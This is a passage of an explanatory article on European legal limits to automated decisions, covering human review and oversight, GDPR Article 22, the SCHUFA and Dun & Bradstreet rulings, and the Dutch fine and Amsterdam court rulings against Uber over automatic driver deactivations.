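# Limits on automated decisions in high-stakes settings, and keeping a person accountable

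## Automated decisions, human review and accountability: the basic ideas

An automated decision is a choice about a person or an action that a machine's output settles, even if a person is nominally involved. Banks use software to grant and refuse credit, welfare agencies to flag suspected fraud, hospitals to rank patients by risk, and armed forces to recommend targets. Lawmakers have often responded by requiring that a person make the decision, check it or answer for it. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) cite a count of more than forty government policies that call for human involvement in algorithmic decisions, and complain that policymakers rarely say what the person is there to do. Some of the confusion arises because lawyers, engineers and philosophers use the same words for different things.

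### One loan application, handled three ways

Suppose a man applies for a loan, and software gives him a low score based on his payment history. At one bank, a loan officer reads the score alongside his payslips, talks to him, and refuses the loan. The score was a recommendation, and she could have lent to him anyway. At a second bank, the software marks the application "refuse", and an officer has to click to confirm before the bank sends the refusal letter. At a third, the bank sends the letter without anyone having looked at the file.

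Suppose software refuses a loan and nobody reads the file. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law of 2016, this is a solely automated decision, meaning one with no meaningful human involvement. A refusal that a loan officer confirms with a click is harder to classify. If she opens the file and sometimes lends even when the software has marked it for refusal, she is deciding. Rejecting or changing the system's output in this way is called an override. If she confirms two hundred refusals in a morning without opening a file, the software has made the decisions.

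Influence on the outcome is therefore what counts. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, read the word "solely" in an older European rule this way. On his reading, a decision can carry a person's name and still be fully automated if nobody actively assessed the machine's result before it became final. He also thought that a score an organisation calls "advice" works as a decision if staff are likely to act on it regardless. That can happen even at the bank where the officer talks to the applicant, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss a problem the machine did not flag.

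### In the loop, on the loop

A person is in the loop when nothing happens until that person acts, and on the loop when the system acts unless the person stops it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the two with a causal test of whether the system still produces an output when the person is removed. If it does not, the person was in the loop. If it does, but the person could have blocked or changed the output, the person was on the loop. Baum and Laux apply this test to an older scale of automation levels, on which one step has the computer carry out its suggestion if a human approves, and the next gives the human a limited time to veto. They argue that the human's role changes in kind between these steps, although the scale treats the difference as one more increment of machine authority.

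By this test, the officer who must click is in the loop, even if she clicks without thinking. If the bank sent all refusals at five o'clock unless she pulled one from the queue, she would be on the loop. If nobody could pull one, people would be off the loop. These labels don't describe whether her involvement does any good. Usage also varies. Crootof and colleagues count anyone involved in a particular decision as in the loop, including some people whom other writers would describe as on the loop.

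Someone also has to choose where the loop begins and ends. An elevator has had no human in its loop since the operators left, if its task is to travel to a requested floor. If the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger is in the loop every time. The same choice matters more in war. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Crootof and colleagues point out that a definition so focused on selecting and attacking leaves out the people who build and run systems that merely recommend targets, although those recommendations can also get people killed. (Diplomats and philosophers who ask for "meaningful human control" want enough control for the outcome to be attributable to a person, and they disagree about how much that is.)

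One person can hold several positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes in emergencies too quickly for anyone to intervene. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. For braking, the most the driver can do is adjust the settings beforehand.

A separate distinction is between human review and human oversight. Human review is a person's check of an individual output, either before it takes effect or after someone contests it, as when the officer looks again at this man's refusal. Human oversight is a person's supervision of a running system, with power to intervene or stop it, without approving each output. A risk manager who watches refusal rates across the bank and can suspend the software exercises oversight, though she may never see the man's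 file. Baum and Laux set a demanding standard for oversight, requiring the overseer to be systematically prepared and in a position to notice trouble and intervene so as to reduce the risk substantially. An officer who rubber-stamps every refusal is in the loop but fails that standard, while a well-placed supervisor on the loop may protect applicants better. Baum and Laux also worry about giving both jobs to one person, since someone whose own input keeps the process running may be too involved to criticise it.

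### What "responsible" can mean

In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship and ten sailors died. Crootof and colleagues retell the case from press reports. The navigation system had proved prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering control between stations without realising it. The display showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither of two helmsmen noticed. During one accidental transfer, the ship changed direction unexpectedly and seemed impossible to steer.

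Responsibility for the collision can mean four different things. The first is causing it, which the helmsmen, the captain who chose manual mode, and whoever designed the display all did. Something can cause harm without being to blame, as a faulty component does. The second is having the job of keeping the ship safe, which was the captain's whatever he did that night. The third is deserving blame, which normally depends on what a person knew and could control, and the captain did not know what manual mode did. The fourth is liability, a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it. Liability can fall on someone who did nothing wrong, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake.

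The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide. According to the reporting that Crootof and colleagues quote, nobody who developed or deployed the technology had faced any known consequences, and the Navy later committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the system. Madeleine Elish, a researcher on automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The captain fits the term fairly well, but not perfectly, because he chose the mode. Philosophers also discuss the reverse problem, a responsibility gap, in which someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but no person meets the conditions for blame.

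Accountability, by contrast, is the obligation to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. It can apply even when no harm has occurred, as when a loan officer has to justify a sound refusal to an auditor. A person can cause harm without having to answer to anyone, or hold a role for years without anyone asking how they perform it. An accountable person may explain a decision fully and be found blameless, and an insurer can pay compensation without explaining anything.

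According to a line that circulates widely online, managers should not let a computer decide anything in their place, for the sole reason that "a computer can never be held accountable". People usually credit the line, on thin evidence, to an IBM training document from 1979. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, believes that an image of the page first appeared online in a tweet of February 2017. Someone had reportedly found the page among their father's work papers, and the person who posted the image later wrote that a flood had destroyed the page in 2019. Staff at IBM's corporate archive could not find the document when they searched for it, although branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. The page may well be genuine, but nobody has been able to confirm it.

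In any case, the conclusion follows only if no person or organisation can answer for what the computer does. A forklift cannot answer for itself either, and we expect the firm that runs it to answer instead. Masley, in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, goes further. He argues that people can monitor and correct software much more easily than they can employees, and that computers are exempt only from social punishment, which is just a means to an end. He has a point about correction, but accountability also includes explaining decisions. A bank that quietly retrains its model after a complaint has not explained its decision to the man it refused.

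### Four reasons for requiring a person

The most obvious reason for human review is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often did not check, charged them, and began to seize wages and tax refunds if they did not reply, all with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case, as Crootof and colleagues report. The gap may not be due to the reviewers, since the two groups of cases may have differed, and 44% is still a very high error rate. Reviewers can also correct for circumstances that the software ignores. For instance, a medical risk score may assume that transfusions are available, which misleads a doctor whose patient refuses them on religious grounds. Whether reviewers improve results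 has to be tested, and if they make results worse, this reason counts against having them.

Respect for the person judged does not depend on accuracy in that way. Bygrave suggested that simply being judged by a machine might, in some circumstances, insult someone's dignity enough to count as a significant effect in law. The worry is that the institution deals with a "data shadow", a thin and often misleading record, instead of the person. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called the strong version of this view "neo-Luddite". In a weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, a human protects dignity by doing something useful, such as considering individual circumstances or listening to an objection. This version is easier to defend, but it makes dignity depend on how well the human does the job, so a reviewer who never opens the file does not protect it.

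Automation can also make decisions harder to contest. Someone who has lost a job or been refused parole needs reasons to decide whether to accept the decision or fight it, and some algorithms cannot give reasons that a person could follow. A human can, though those reasons may be made up afterwards. Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman found that people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, though where the data came from mattered far more. Crootof and colleagues infer that adding a person might make a decision look more legitimate even if the person's explanation is worthless.

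Finally, a rule may require a person to be involved so that someone must answer for the result. This is fair if the person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision, but otherwise the institution has only found someone to blame.

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles in all. The others include slowing a system down, taking over when it breaks, and protecting jobs, which professionals often defend by talking about errors.

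These reasons can call for different arrangements. To catch errors, the bank's officer must be able to change the result. To explain a refusal, she needs to understand how the software reached it but, as Crootof and colleagues note, she doesn't need the power to change it. To give applicants a real right to contest a decision, she needs both, though perhaps only after the decision and only for applicants who object. A senior manager could answer for the lending model without reading any individual application, but that would do little for an applicant who wants a person to consider his case. The weight of each reason also depends on the setting. Intercepting a missile doesn't raise a question of the target's dignity, so the case for a person in missile defence has to rest on other grounds. In criminal sentencing, Crootof and colleagues think that dignity and the need to give reasons might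 justify keeping a judge even if an algorithm predicted reoffending more accurately.

### From the French act of 1978 to the GDPR

France restricted automated decisions in January 1978, before most of the technology now under discussion existed. The final text, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), is stricter for courts than for everyone else. Under Article 2, a court ruling that involves an assessment of human behaviour may not be based on an automated profile of someone's personality. Administrative and private decisions may not be based *solely* on such a profile. A bank could therefore use a profile as long as something else also counted, but a judge could not base a ruling on one even after checking it carefully, which suggests that the rule was meant to do more than catch errors. Article 3 gave people a right to know and contest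 the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

Few countries followed at first. Bygrave names Portugal and Spain, which passed similar provisions in the early 1990s. The European Commission meanwhile proposed a rule for the whole Community. In 1990 it justified the rule by saying that people should be able to take part in decisions that matter to them. In 1992 it added that a machine's result looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. This second reason also casts doubt on involving a person as the remedy, because a person who defers to the machine is not much of a safeguard against it.

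The Commission also considered automated lending. In 1992 it wrote that a bank could approve loans on the score alone, but that a low score called for some protection of the applicant, such as a "flesh and blood" study of the case before a final decision. This focuses human review on the cases where applicants have most to lose, but it does not catch loans that the software should not have granted.

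The resulting Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to a decision that has legal effects or significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance at work. It no longer included the special rule for courts. Bygrave reads the article as covering a refusal of credit after an automated analysis of payment history, but not a cash machine's refusal to serve an overdrawn customer. The article made exceptions for contracts and for decisions that a law authorised, in most cases with safeguards such as a chance to put one's point of view. Governments could choose how to implement the right. Belgium prohibited such decisions, whereas Norway left it to each person to object.

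Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards because it collapsed if any one of its conditions failed. He still wanted its principle in data protection laws everywhere. The GDPR replaced Article 15 with Article 22, which on its face gives stronger protection, according to *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, a chapter comparing the two. France kept its older distinction between court rulings and other decisions. In April 2018, a month before the GDPR began to apply, a committee of the National Assembly adopted Forteza (2018), *Amendement no CL104*. The amendment again barred court rulings based on automated assessments of personality, but restricted other decisions only when automated processing was their sole basis.

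## When European law counts a decision as solely automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Like the 1995 rule it replaced, it applies only if there is a decision, automated processing alone produces it, and the effect is serious. The case of the man whose loan application nobody read easily meets these conditions. Cases are harder when an organisation says that it only supplies a score, or that a person was involved somewhere.

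### The conditions

The word "decision" covers more than formal rulings. Under Recital 71, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, a decision may include a "measure", so blocking an account can count even if nobody sends a letter about it. The decision also doesn't have to involve profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour, such as their health or reliability. Unlike the 1995 rule, Article 22 treats profiling as only one kind of automated processing, so it can also cover a speeding fine that a computer issues straight from a camera reading.

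A decision still counts as "solely" automated if a person merely clicks to confirm it, but regulators and courts have had to work out how much more a reviewer must do. The answer determines whether Article 22 applies at all, because the article has no intermediate category. If a loan officer really does weigh the file, even badly, the applicant loses all of the article's protection, including the right to contest the decision, and would have to rely on the GDPR's general rules or on consumer and discrimination law.

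A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights, for instance by cancelling a contract or refusing a benefit that the law provides for. "Similarly significant" effects are harder to define. Recital 71 gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), an article in the marketing trade press, choosing which version of an advertisement someone sees will generally not have such effects, but suspending an account or screening people for eligibility can.

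### When an organisation may automate anyway

One of Article 22's three exceptions lets an organisation fully automate a decision if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection regulators interpreted "necessary" to mean that no less intrusive method would be equally effective. Their example was an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and may have no practical way to find suitable candidates without using software to sift out irrelevant applications. A bank that receives forty loan applications a week would struggle to make that argument.

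An EU or national law may also authorise the decision, provided that the law contains suitable safeguards. Recital 71 mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as an example. The remaining exception is the person's explicit consent. Consent has to be free, though, and an applicant who can get a loan only by agreeing to an automated assessment has little choice. Organisations in the EU cannot rely on their own legitimate interests, although organisations in the UK now can under its looser rules.

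Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, that law sets the safeguards.

These safeguards apply to decisions that the article already permits, so a bank cannot make an unlawful refusal lawful by adding an appeals desk. In *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), the law firm Mills & Reeve concludes from the Uber case that a human should remain available to step back in when people feel that automation has treated them unfairly. That is sound advice for a company that can rely on an exception, but without one, the company needs to involve a person before the decision takes effect.

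Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, which include data about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. An organisation may base a solely automated decision on such data only if the person has explicitly consented to their use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. A contract that requires the decision is not enough. The organisation must also have suitable safeguards in both cases.

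Organisations can also end up processing sensitive data they didn't ask for. In 2022 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held that the name of an official's partner counted as sensitive because readers could infer the official's sexual orientation from it. By that reasoning, a lender's software may well be using sensitive data if it processes bank statements that show union dues or payments to a clinic.

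### SCHUFA and the score that was already a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, sells banks and other firms a score that estimates how likely someone is to pay what they owe. SCHUFA groups the person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes that person will behave as they did. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it unfavourable information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to delete some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only informed its customers, who made the actual decisions.

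The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She took the matter to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be a decision under Article 22. The Court ruled in December 2023 (case C-634/21) that the calculation is such a decision if a third party that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

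The Court reached this conclusion by working through the article's conditions. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and SCHUFA's scoring was plainly profiling. For the effect on OQ, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. The score therefore affected her significantly, even though SCHUFA itself does not refuse loans.

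The Court was also worried that dividing the work between two companies would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe no Article 22 safeguards for the score, and OQ could not demand from it the information that the GDPR requires about automated decisions. The bank might owe her that information but would not usually have it.

This is a persuasive argument about credit agencies, and it fits Bygrave's older point that a score can work as a decision whatever an organisation calls it. However, it depends on there being two organisations. A bank that calculates its own score has both the score and the customer, so there is no comparable gap, though it remains to be asked whether the bank's staff meaningfully decide. Commentators sometimes conflate these situations. A column on a German finance site, cash-online's *Der teuerste Satz des Jahres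 lautet* (2026), moves from SCHUFA to a warning that someone who merely clicks "confirm" may not have decided anything. The warning is a fair reading of "solely", but SCHUFA was not about whether such a click counts as a human decision.

The Court also settled an old argument about the word "right" by holding that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it. The 1995 rule had let each government choose between a prohibition and a right that people had to invoke. A prohibition matters most for people who have never heard of Article 22. In a survey published by the Dutch data protection authority in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention, PPC Land reports.

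### What "draws strongly" leaves open

A refusal "in almost all cases" is evidently enough, but the Court did not say how much lower the refusal rate could be. If a bank refuses 70% of applicants with low scores, that doesn't show how much the score mattered, because an officer who reads every file may refuse many of the same people for the missed payments that lowered their scores. Another bank might look only at the score but refuse just 30% of low-scoring applicants because it sets a lower threshold. Measuring how strongly a lender draws on a score requires knowing what it would have decided if the same applicant had a different score. Applicants have no way to find that out, and SCHUFA may not know either.

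A score can also determine the outcome in one direction only. For example, a bank may refuse everyone below a threshold but check the income and debts of everyone above it before lending. The Wiesbaden court's finding was about low scores, so it seems that the same software could make a decision about OQ but only supply information about an applicant with a high score.

A credit agency also doesn't control how its customers use its scores. A phone company might reject anyone below a certain score, while a bank treats the same score as one of ten factors. The agency would then be making an automated decision when it sends the score to the phone company, but not when it sends it to the bank. This gives agencies an incentive to have customers promise in writing that the score never determines their decisions, and an applicant will struggle to prove that a customer has broken the promise.

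To qualify for an exception, an agency will usually need a law that authorises its scoring, because it usually has no contract with the people it scores and they have rarely given it explicit consent to decide about them. Germany had a provision on scoring, section 31 of its Federal Data Protection Act, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it was compatible with EU law. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden judges and warned that national rules may not undercut the GDPR's general requirements. In February 2024 the German cabinet approved a replacement that would, among other things, have kept home addresses and social network data out of credit scores, but the governing coalition collapsed before parliament had passed it.

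Courts and regulators have continued to rule on automated credit checks in the meantime. PPC Land reports that a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain individual score calculations, and that a Berlin court in August 2026 upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting a site. In Austria, the data protection authority ruled in September 2025 that automated credit-scoring indicators were unlawful under Article 22. The solar case suggests that German authorities apply Article 22 beyond loans, since customers stood to lose a quote for solar panels.

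### Uber's automatic deactivations

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically and for telling drivers too little about it. The fine is the largest so far for automated decisions, and no third party complicated the case. The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French regulator through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The Dutch authority took it over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

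The authority's findings concern incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026), a summary on the website of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the national regulators' joint body. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Sterling, who reviewed the decision of 17 August for Reuters, reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (2026) that the suspected fraud included making needless detours to inflate the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them.

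The CNIL, the French regulator, worked with the Dutch authority on the case. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) reports the central finding that all of these deactivations were automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". They also affected drivers significantly, because a driver with a blocked account can't take rides or earn money from them. Given these findings, there was no need to ask how strongly anyone relied on a score, since the same software assessed the driver and blocked the account.

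Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it did not permanently deactivate such accounts without human review. It also denied ever having automated permanent deactivations, which contradicts the authority's finding about drivers with low ratings. The courts will have to settle that dispute. Uber's claim that suspensions were brief concerns how seriously they affected drivers. Losing an hour's work is less serious than losing a month's, but the published summaries do not include the length of the suspensions.

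The company also says its current policies include human reviews and ways to dispute a suspension. PersonalData.IO, in *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), says drivers got no warning and no chance to appeal. This Swiss group helped the drivers obtain their data and is preparing a claim for compensation, so it is not neutral. Both accounts may be true, since Uber is describing its policies now. According to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026), the company says it stopped the fraud suspensions in question in 2021 and deactivations based on ratings in 2022.

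Uber calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only that year and excludes drivers suspended on suspicion of fraud. The authority has not published its own total. It set the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, not per driver. The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of worldwide turnover, or about €1.78 billion for Uber, and the authority imposed a little under half of that. Neither regulator says in its summary whether Uber tried to rely on the contract exception, which would be its most natural defence if a court agrees that no human was involved. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

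### The right to an explanation

Contesting a decision is hard without knowing what led to it. Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention explanations. Recital 71 does, but it is not binding. Article 15, on access to one's own data, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed for years over whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of one's own result.

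The Court of Justice took up the question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough. An Austrian court held that the agency had not given her enough information about how it reached this result. When she tried to enforce that ruling, the authorities in Vienna considered that the agency had already complied.

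The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data to reach that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. For instance, the agency might say that she would have passed with one missed payment instead of three.

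An explanation of this kind, often called a counterfactual, is possible even for a model whose workings nobody can readily interpret. The agency can change one input, rerun the model and see whether the result changes. But dozens of changes may each have been enough to alter the result, and the agency chooses which to mention. The woman might learn that she would have passed if she had lived longer at her address, without learning why that should matter for a phone contract. A counterfactual is useful to someone who wants to correct an error in the record or improve their chances next time, but less so to someone who thinks the model itself is unreasonable.

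The Court's words "actually applied" create a further difficulty for companies that use opaque models. A company can train a simpler model to imitate the opaque one and explain that one instead. But if the two models diverge in this woman's case, even a clear and convincing explanation may not describe how the agency assessed her. The Court made no exception for systems that are hard to explain, so a company that chooses one takes on that risk.

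Companies can still invoke trade secrets, but if they believe an explanation would reveal protected information, they must give that information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National laws may not exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austria's did. SCHUFA therefore could not refuse OQ an explanation today just by saying that the factors and weights were secret.

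In April 2026 the Dutch authority opened a consultation on a 31-page draft about explanations. According to PPC Land, the draft covers the boundary between general and specific explanations and how far trade secrets can limit disclosure. That boundary is important for opaque models, because a lender can say in general terms which data its model uses and what the model predicts, even if it has no idea why a particular applicant was turned down. After the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, such a description is unlikely to be enough for an applicant who asks about their own case.

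The right under Article 15 applies to automated decisions, so a company may avoid the duty to explain by having an employee meaningfully review each case. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, partly closes this gap. For many systems it classes as high-risk, people seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if the decision was not solely automated.

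### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Article 22 currently begins with a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, followed by three exceptions. The amended article would instead list those exceptions as the conditions under which an organisation may make such decisions.

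"Forbidden except in these three cases" and "allowed only in these three cases" permit the same decisions, and the Court had already read the existing right as a prohibition. The change of form could still matter, but only at the margins, because courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and might read a list of permissions more generously.

The change to the contract exception is more substantial. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. The bank in the earlier example, which refused a man a loan without anyone having read his file, currently has to explain why its staff could not have read it. Under the Commission's text, it would be enough that the bank needs some decision about his creditworthiness before it lends to him. He could still ask for a human to intervene, but only after the refusal,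 not before it as the Commission had suggested in 1992.

The first argument for the change is that the current rule encourages weak human involvement. A company that is unsure whether it may automate can assign an employee to approve the results, and if a court accepts this as meaningful, the customer loses the right to contest the decision. An openly automated decision with a proper appeal might serve the customer better. It would also be quicker and cheaper, and companies would know more clearly what they may do. Supporters of the wider reform also blame regulators. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, writes that regulators' "maximalist readings" of data law made the reform necessary.

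But the proposal shifts the burden to the person affected, who has to learn that software made the decision, know that they can object, and find time to do so, perhaps while they have no income. The Dutch survey suggests that many people would not know they can object. A later review may also come too late for a driver who has already lost a week's earnings or a tenant who has lost the flat. Whether a check before every decision protects people better than an appeal for those who object depends largely on how many errors the checks catch. If reviewers approve nearly everything, people would lose little protection under the proposal.

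Uber might still have lost under the new text. PPC Land remarks that the analysis would have looked different, which is true of the contract exception. But Uber would still have had to show that deactivating a driver automatically was necessary for its contract with that driver, and to offer human intervention and a way to contest the decision. If PersonalData.IO is right that drivers had no opportunity to appeal, Uber would have failed to meet that last requirement under either version.

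The Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments negotiate, seems to have dropped the idea early. In March, EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, wrote in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the Council's first compromise text appeared to have removed the changes to the structure of Article 22, and welcomed their removal. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, which it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) summarise the position's main changes to the GDPR, and neither lists a change to Article 22. This fits EDRi's account, although the summaries may have left out a smaller amendment.

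Other parts of the Council's position could affect automated decisions indirectly. Lewis Silkin explains that companies could treat a request for access to data as excessive if they can show abusive intent, for instance when someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. Since the right to an explanation is part of the right of access, companies might try to use this against persistent applicants. The Council also supports a new provision that would generally let companies process personal data for AI without consent, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). That would make it easier to build a scoring system, but a company that lets the system decide on its own would still have to comply with Article 22.

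The amendments were not yet law at the start of December 2026, so the 2016 wording of Article 22 still applied, together with the Court's reading of it in SCHUFA. When the Council agreed its position in late October, the European Parliament had not adopted one, and the two still have to negotiate a final text with the Commission. The Paypers reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party tend to favour looser digital rules, while centre-left members want to keep the existing ones and far-right groups increasingly oppose the proposals.

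## What the law requires of a human reviewer

European law provides for human involvement either before a decision takes effect or after someone contests it. If a loan officer genuinely weighs the file before the bank refuses a loan, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to the refusal. If she opens the file only after the applicant complains, the article still applies because software alone made the decision. Her review is then only a safeguard, and the refusal must still fall under one of the article's exceptions.

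### Why a firm might add a nominal reviewer

A bank benefits far more from having an officer review a case before the refusal than after it, because none of Article 22's requirements apply if a court accepts that the officer took a real part in the decision.

At ten minutes a file, properly reviewing two hundred refusals would take a reviewer more than thirty-three hours, while clicking "confirm" on all of them takes a few minutes. A bank that wants to avoid Article 22 therefore has a reason to use as little human involvement as a court will accept. How much harm this does depends on how well courts and regulators can distinguish real review from routine confirmation.

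### The European regulators' test

The EU's data protection regulators said in their 2018 guidelines that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. They still consider a decision solely automated if an employee routinely applies the software's results without influencing them. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on Dutch case law, summarises their test as requiring that the involvement be more than symbolic and that the person have the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines add that this person should consider all the relevant data. Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022), a Leiden University blog, quote a passage saying that a decision is not solely automated if someone reviews the result and takes other factors into account in reaching the final decision.

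A loan officer who must ask head office before lending to anyone the software has rejected lacks authority. If she may lend but doesn't know what lowers a score, she probably lacks competence. If her screen shows the score but not the payslips, she cannot consider all the relevant data.

An officer could meet all these conditions and still agree with the software every time, either because it is right or because she defers to it. In a guide on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal articles, a law firm warns clients that a person who never departs from the system's recommendation may look like a rubber stamp. That is a fair inference if she has reviewed thousands of varied cases, but a weak one after only twenty easy cases.

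The guidelines set a similar standard for a reviewer who acts after a complaint. She needs the authority and ability to change the decision, and must assess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant has added. She may know more than a reviewer who acts beforehand, because she has heard the applicant's side, but by then the applicant has already gone without the loan.

### The Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola

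On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three linked judgments on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Drivers, supported by the App Drivers and Couriers Union, wanted to know how the companies' software matched them with passengers, set fares and scored them for fraud. In one of the Uber cases, four drivers who had lost their accounts over alleged fraud argued that software had made the decision.

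Uber replied that people had made the decision. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of Uber's operational risk team then took the final decision. Internal protocols told them to analyse other facts and circumstances before confirming or ruling out fraud. On paper, this procedure appears to fit the regulators' test well. The Amsterdam district court had accepted in 2021 that the employees' involvement was meaningful, according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq.

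The Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the result, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. Fountain Court Chambers, one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer, quotes the court as finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, is more careful, saying that Uber had not shown that its Kraków risk team did much more than a symbolic review. On this wording, the court found that Uber lacked proof, not that the employees had looked at nothing. A company that relies on human review therefore needs records of what its reviewers examined and what difference it made.

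The court ruled differently for the fourth driver. Uber said that its staff had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and nobody disputed it. The court found this enough to make real human intervention plausible, so Article 22 did not apply. This left the driver with fewer rights under the GDPR than the other three, whom Uber had not interviewed. The driver also failed to show that Uber had wrongly refused a request for information.

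An interview is a sensible but unreliable sign of real review. An employee can hold a polite conversation with no power to change the outcome, and a careful investigator can use location records to clear a driver without phoning anyone. The court seems to have treated the lack of contact as evidence that nobody had really reviewed the cases, and Article 22 itself doesn't require a hearing in advance. BDK Advokati concludes that people must have a real opportunity to express their views before a company reaches such a decision, which is good practice but probably goes further than the ruling.

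The judgments covered more than deactivations. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) reports that the court also counted assigning rides, rating drivers, and calculating prices and fraud scores as automated decisions. The district court had thought that assigning rides affected drivers too little to qualify.

For these decisions, the companies had to disclose which factors the software considered and how much weight each had at an aggregate level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola objected that this would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters. The court accepted that they could withhold some details, but found a total refusal disproportionate. Uber was slow to comply and incurred penalty payments of €584,000 in October 2023, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions.

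The court limited the right to such information to solely automated decisions, so a company gains more from having a nominal reviewer. Metikoš disagrees with the court. The GDPR gives people a right to information about automated decision-making and, "at least in those cases" that Article 22 covers, about the logic involved. He thinks "at least" leaves room for other cases, and points out that the Austrian data protection authority granted a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated. He worries about decisions that a person formally makes but an algorithm largely shapes. The AI Act has since filled part of this gap.

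### What Article 14 of the AI Act adds

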